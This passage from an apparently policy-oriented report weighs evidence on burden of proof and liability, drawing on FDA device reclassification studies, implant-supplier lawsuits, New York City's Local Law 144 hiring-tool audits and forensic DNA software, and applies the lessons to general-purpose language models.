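In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lighter class. On its own initiative, the FDA moved twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, from approval to clearance. Another 56, such as ventilator tubing, went from clearance to almost no review. The savings could be large. In an earlier survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for an approved device and $24 million for a cleared one. Rogers compared each type with similar ones whose class did not change at the time, and found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

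After the move from approval to clearance, patents and new device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. Entry by companies new to the FDA rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 companies a year per device type, so the increase is about three extra companies per device type every five years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50% among those with the most. This is strong evidence that a heavy burden of proof favours established firms.

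The evidence on safety is less clear. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after the move from approval to clearance, though his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler described these results as mixed and somewhat noisy in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of Rogers's paper.

When devices moved from clearance to almost no review, however, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison groups, and the prices of the procedures that used them fell by 32%. Rogers attributes the gain in safety mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, companies could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, and they lost that defence once they no longer needed clearance. Safety improved more at large companies, which have assets to lose, than at small ones, which can escape large damages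 through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and their safety did not improve.

These results match the liability row of the table, including the exception for companies that cannot pay. But the FDA moved devices it considered relatively safe, so the results do not show what would happen if it stopped reviewing randomly chosen devices. Adverse event reports are also an imperfect count of injuries. Rogers checked his results against the number of procedures performed, but could do so for only 15 of the 56 types.

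Rogers also found that safety after a move depended on how long a type of device had existed. His estimates predict no loss of safety from moving a type from approval to clearance once it is about 30 years old, or from moving it to almost no review once it is about 63 years old. Few AI products belong to a type that old. Age matters because engineers learn over time how a type of device fails. A developer that replaces its model every few months may replace those known faults with new ones. The companies that made safer devices did so because injured patients could sue them. People who lose a job or a loan because of a wrong score have much weaker claims, so developers of hiring or credit software would not face the same pressure if a requirement of proof were removed.

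### Lawsuits against suppliers and makers

The evidence has suggested that, on average, liability encourages innovation, partly because companies that fear lawsuits invest in safer designs. Business groups often argue that it discourages innovation, and Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that it did so in one important case, the market for medical implants.

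Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product proved harmful. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers concluded that their small sales to implant makers were not worth the risk, and many stopped selling to them. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990.

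Implant patents by American companies fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which faced similar demand but had better access to other suppliers. This suggests that patients' fear of implants does not fully explain the decline. DuPont's own work on polymers did not suffer. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that did not help design or make the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from harm avoided.

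When the defendant is the company that made the device, the effect is milder. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category to the FDA. Submissions recovered soon after the lawsuit ended, other categories were unaffected, and the devices introduced during and after litigation were safer.

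The 2024 study also has evidence on the advantage of ignorance. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected adverse event reports on about 100 product categories in a database it never made public. Galasso and Luo found that whether such information was public significantly affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. They add that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. AI developers release improved versions all the time. If courts treated every improvement as an admission of a defect, developers would have a reason to delay repairs, or at least to avoid recording why they made them.

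Medical implants are very different from software, and both studies mostly cover large companies that patients could sue for physical injury. The study of suppliers is still the closest comparison for general-purpose AI, because DuPont, like a language model developer, sold one product to customers in many industries and earned little from the riskiest of them.

### New York City's hiring audits

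New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex and race. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. Employers must publish the results and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a low ratio can remain legal under it as long as the employer publishes the figures.

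Each employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The law applies only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including people's. An employer that gives the output the same weight as an interview is not covered, even if another employer must audit the same tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for these documents, as a determined applicant might. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer uses a tool the law covers, so the missing audits do not prove that employers were breaking the law. The sample was also limited to employers that recruit Cornell graduates,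 and the search took place only about four months after the law came into force.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and not published it. One employer had removed from its website a report with low ratios for two groups. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants the statistic they need for the first step of a discrimination claim, and Local Law 144 offers the employer no protection in return.

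Breaking the law is cheap by comparison. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. An employer that sees a 1% chance of paying the maximum has an expected penalty of about $5,500, so legal advice to keep quiet would make sense.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined every audit they could find up to November 2024. There were 116, published by 31 organisations. About half (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers were not hiding every bad result, although each audit contains many ratios and some of the groups were small. The audits had problems that a minimal-paperwork incentive would predict:

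- Some auditors tested invented applicants, and at least one audit gave them scores from a random number generator. Random scores treat every group alike on average, so they reveal nothing about the tool.
- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several cases it was missing for most of them.
- Of the 25 audit reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13, and some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period.
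- Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a tool had changed between audits.

An employer can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. This saves a small employer money, but the audit is weak evidence of how the tool performs with that employer's settings. Software can reduce the cost further, but it does not help if half the applicants are missing from the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their auditing company built to automate compliance, and list the quality of employers' data among the problems they met.

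The city enforced the law weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The model predicts that employers will produce thin paperwork or none when a penalty is this unlikely, and both are common in the evidence.

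Enforcement may now become stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. If the number of published audits rises while the law's text stays the same, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement had been the main obstacle. If it doesn't, the more likely explanation is that employers are free to decide whether the law applies to them.

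Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that Local Law 144 also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer in the 2024 survey had stopped using them for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere. Nobody has established whether applicants were better off, since the people who replaced the tools also make biased decisions and do not have to publish their impact ratios.

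Unlike the studies of devices, Local Law 144 provides direct evidence about AI, but mostly about the companies that use it. Employers must pay for the audit, although most lease their tools from developers over whom the city may have no authority. A developer has a reason to test only if enough customers ask for an audit, and few seem to have asked.

### Forensic software makers

The evidence on whether courts change developers' behaviour comes from individual episodes. In 2016 PCAST wrote that published studies supported DNA-mixture software only for some mixtures of up to three people. Two years later, 31 laboratories published their combined tests of one such program, STRmix, on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people, and presented the work as a response to PCAST. But PCAST can only advise, and courts were already admitting STRmix, so the episode does not show what stricter courts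 would have achieved. There is also no comparison group of laboratories or developers that faced easier rules.

Secrecy seems to have changed less. Courts had usually refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, so its maker had little reason to offer Pickett's lawyers more than a supervised reading of it. Under the *Wakefield* ruling in New York, a developer benefits from publishing its tests and keeping its program secret. A developer selling in New Jersey after *Pickett* has to expect that a court may give defence experts access to the code.

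This kind of pressure is also unusually likely to work on the makers of DNA programs. They sell the programs for one purpose, to laboratories that expect to defend results in court, and a version can stay in use for years. Few developers whose fraud flags or document summaries end up in evidence designed their tools for that use, and most will never hear about the case.

### Models sold for no particular use

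All four rules work best when the developer has a definite product with a stated purpose, and both the FDA's rules and the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on that purpose. A developer can sell a general-purpose language model without specifying a purpose. The AI Act requires the developer to document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. The developer does not have to measure how accurately the model ranks job applicants unless it sells the model for that.

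Suppose 2,000 small firms use the same chatbot to rank applicants, and each pays the developer $300 a year for this use, or $600,000 in total. Testing the chatbot separately would cost each firm $20,000, or $40 million in total, so hardly any firm will do it. The developer could run one shared test for $300,000, but it gains nothing by testing as long as the firms keep paying. The developer's duties under the AI Act may also have passed to each firm. A rejected applicant who sues will probably find that neither the firm nor the developer knows the error rate.

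Making the model's developer liable for every use might get the test done. Or the developer might decide that $600,000 is not worth the risk and forbid the use, much as DuPont stopped shipping polymer to implant makers. But a software company can forbid a use in its terms and still collect subscriptions from customers who ignore the ban. Unless the law also requires the developer to enforce it, a ban like the one in OpenAI's 2025 terms moves the burden of proof to the customer at almost no cost to the developer.

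Congress solved the implant problem by exempting suppliers and leaving responsibility with the companies that designed and made the implants. That arrangement suits a material that stays the same, because an implant maker can test a polymer once and keep buying it. A firm that builds on a language model can test today's version, but unless its contract fixes the version, the developer may replace it next month, and the firm's proof will then describe a model it no longer uses.
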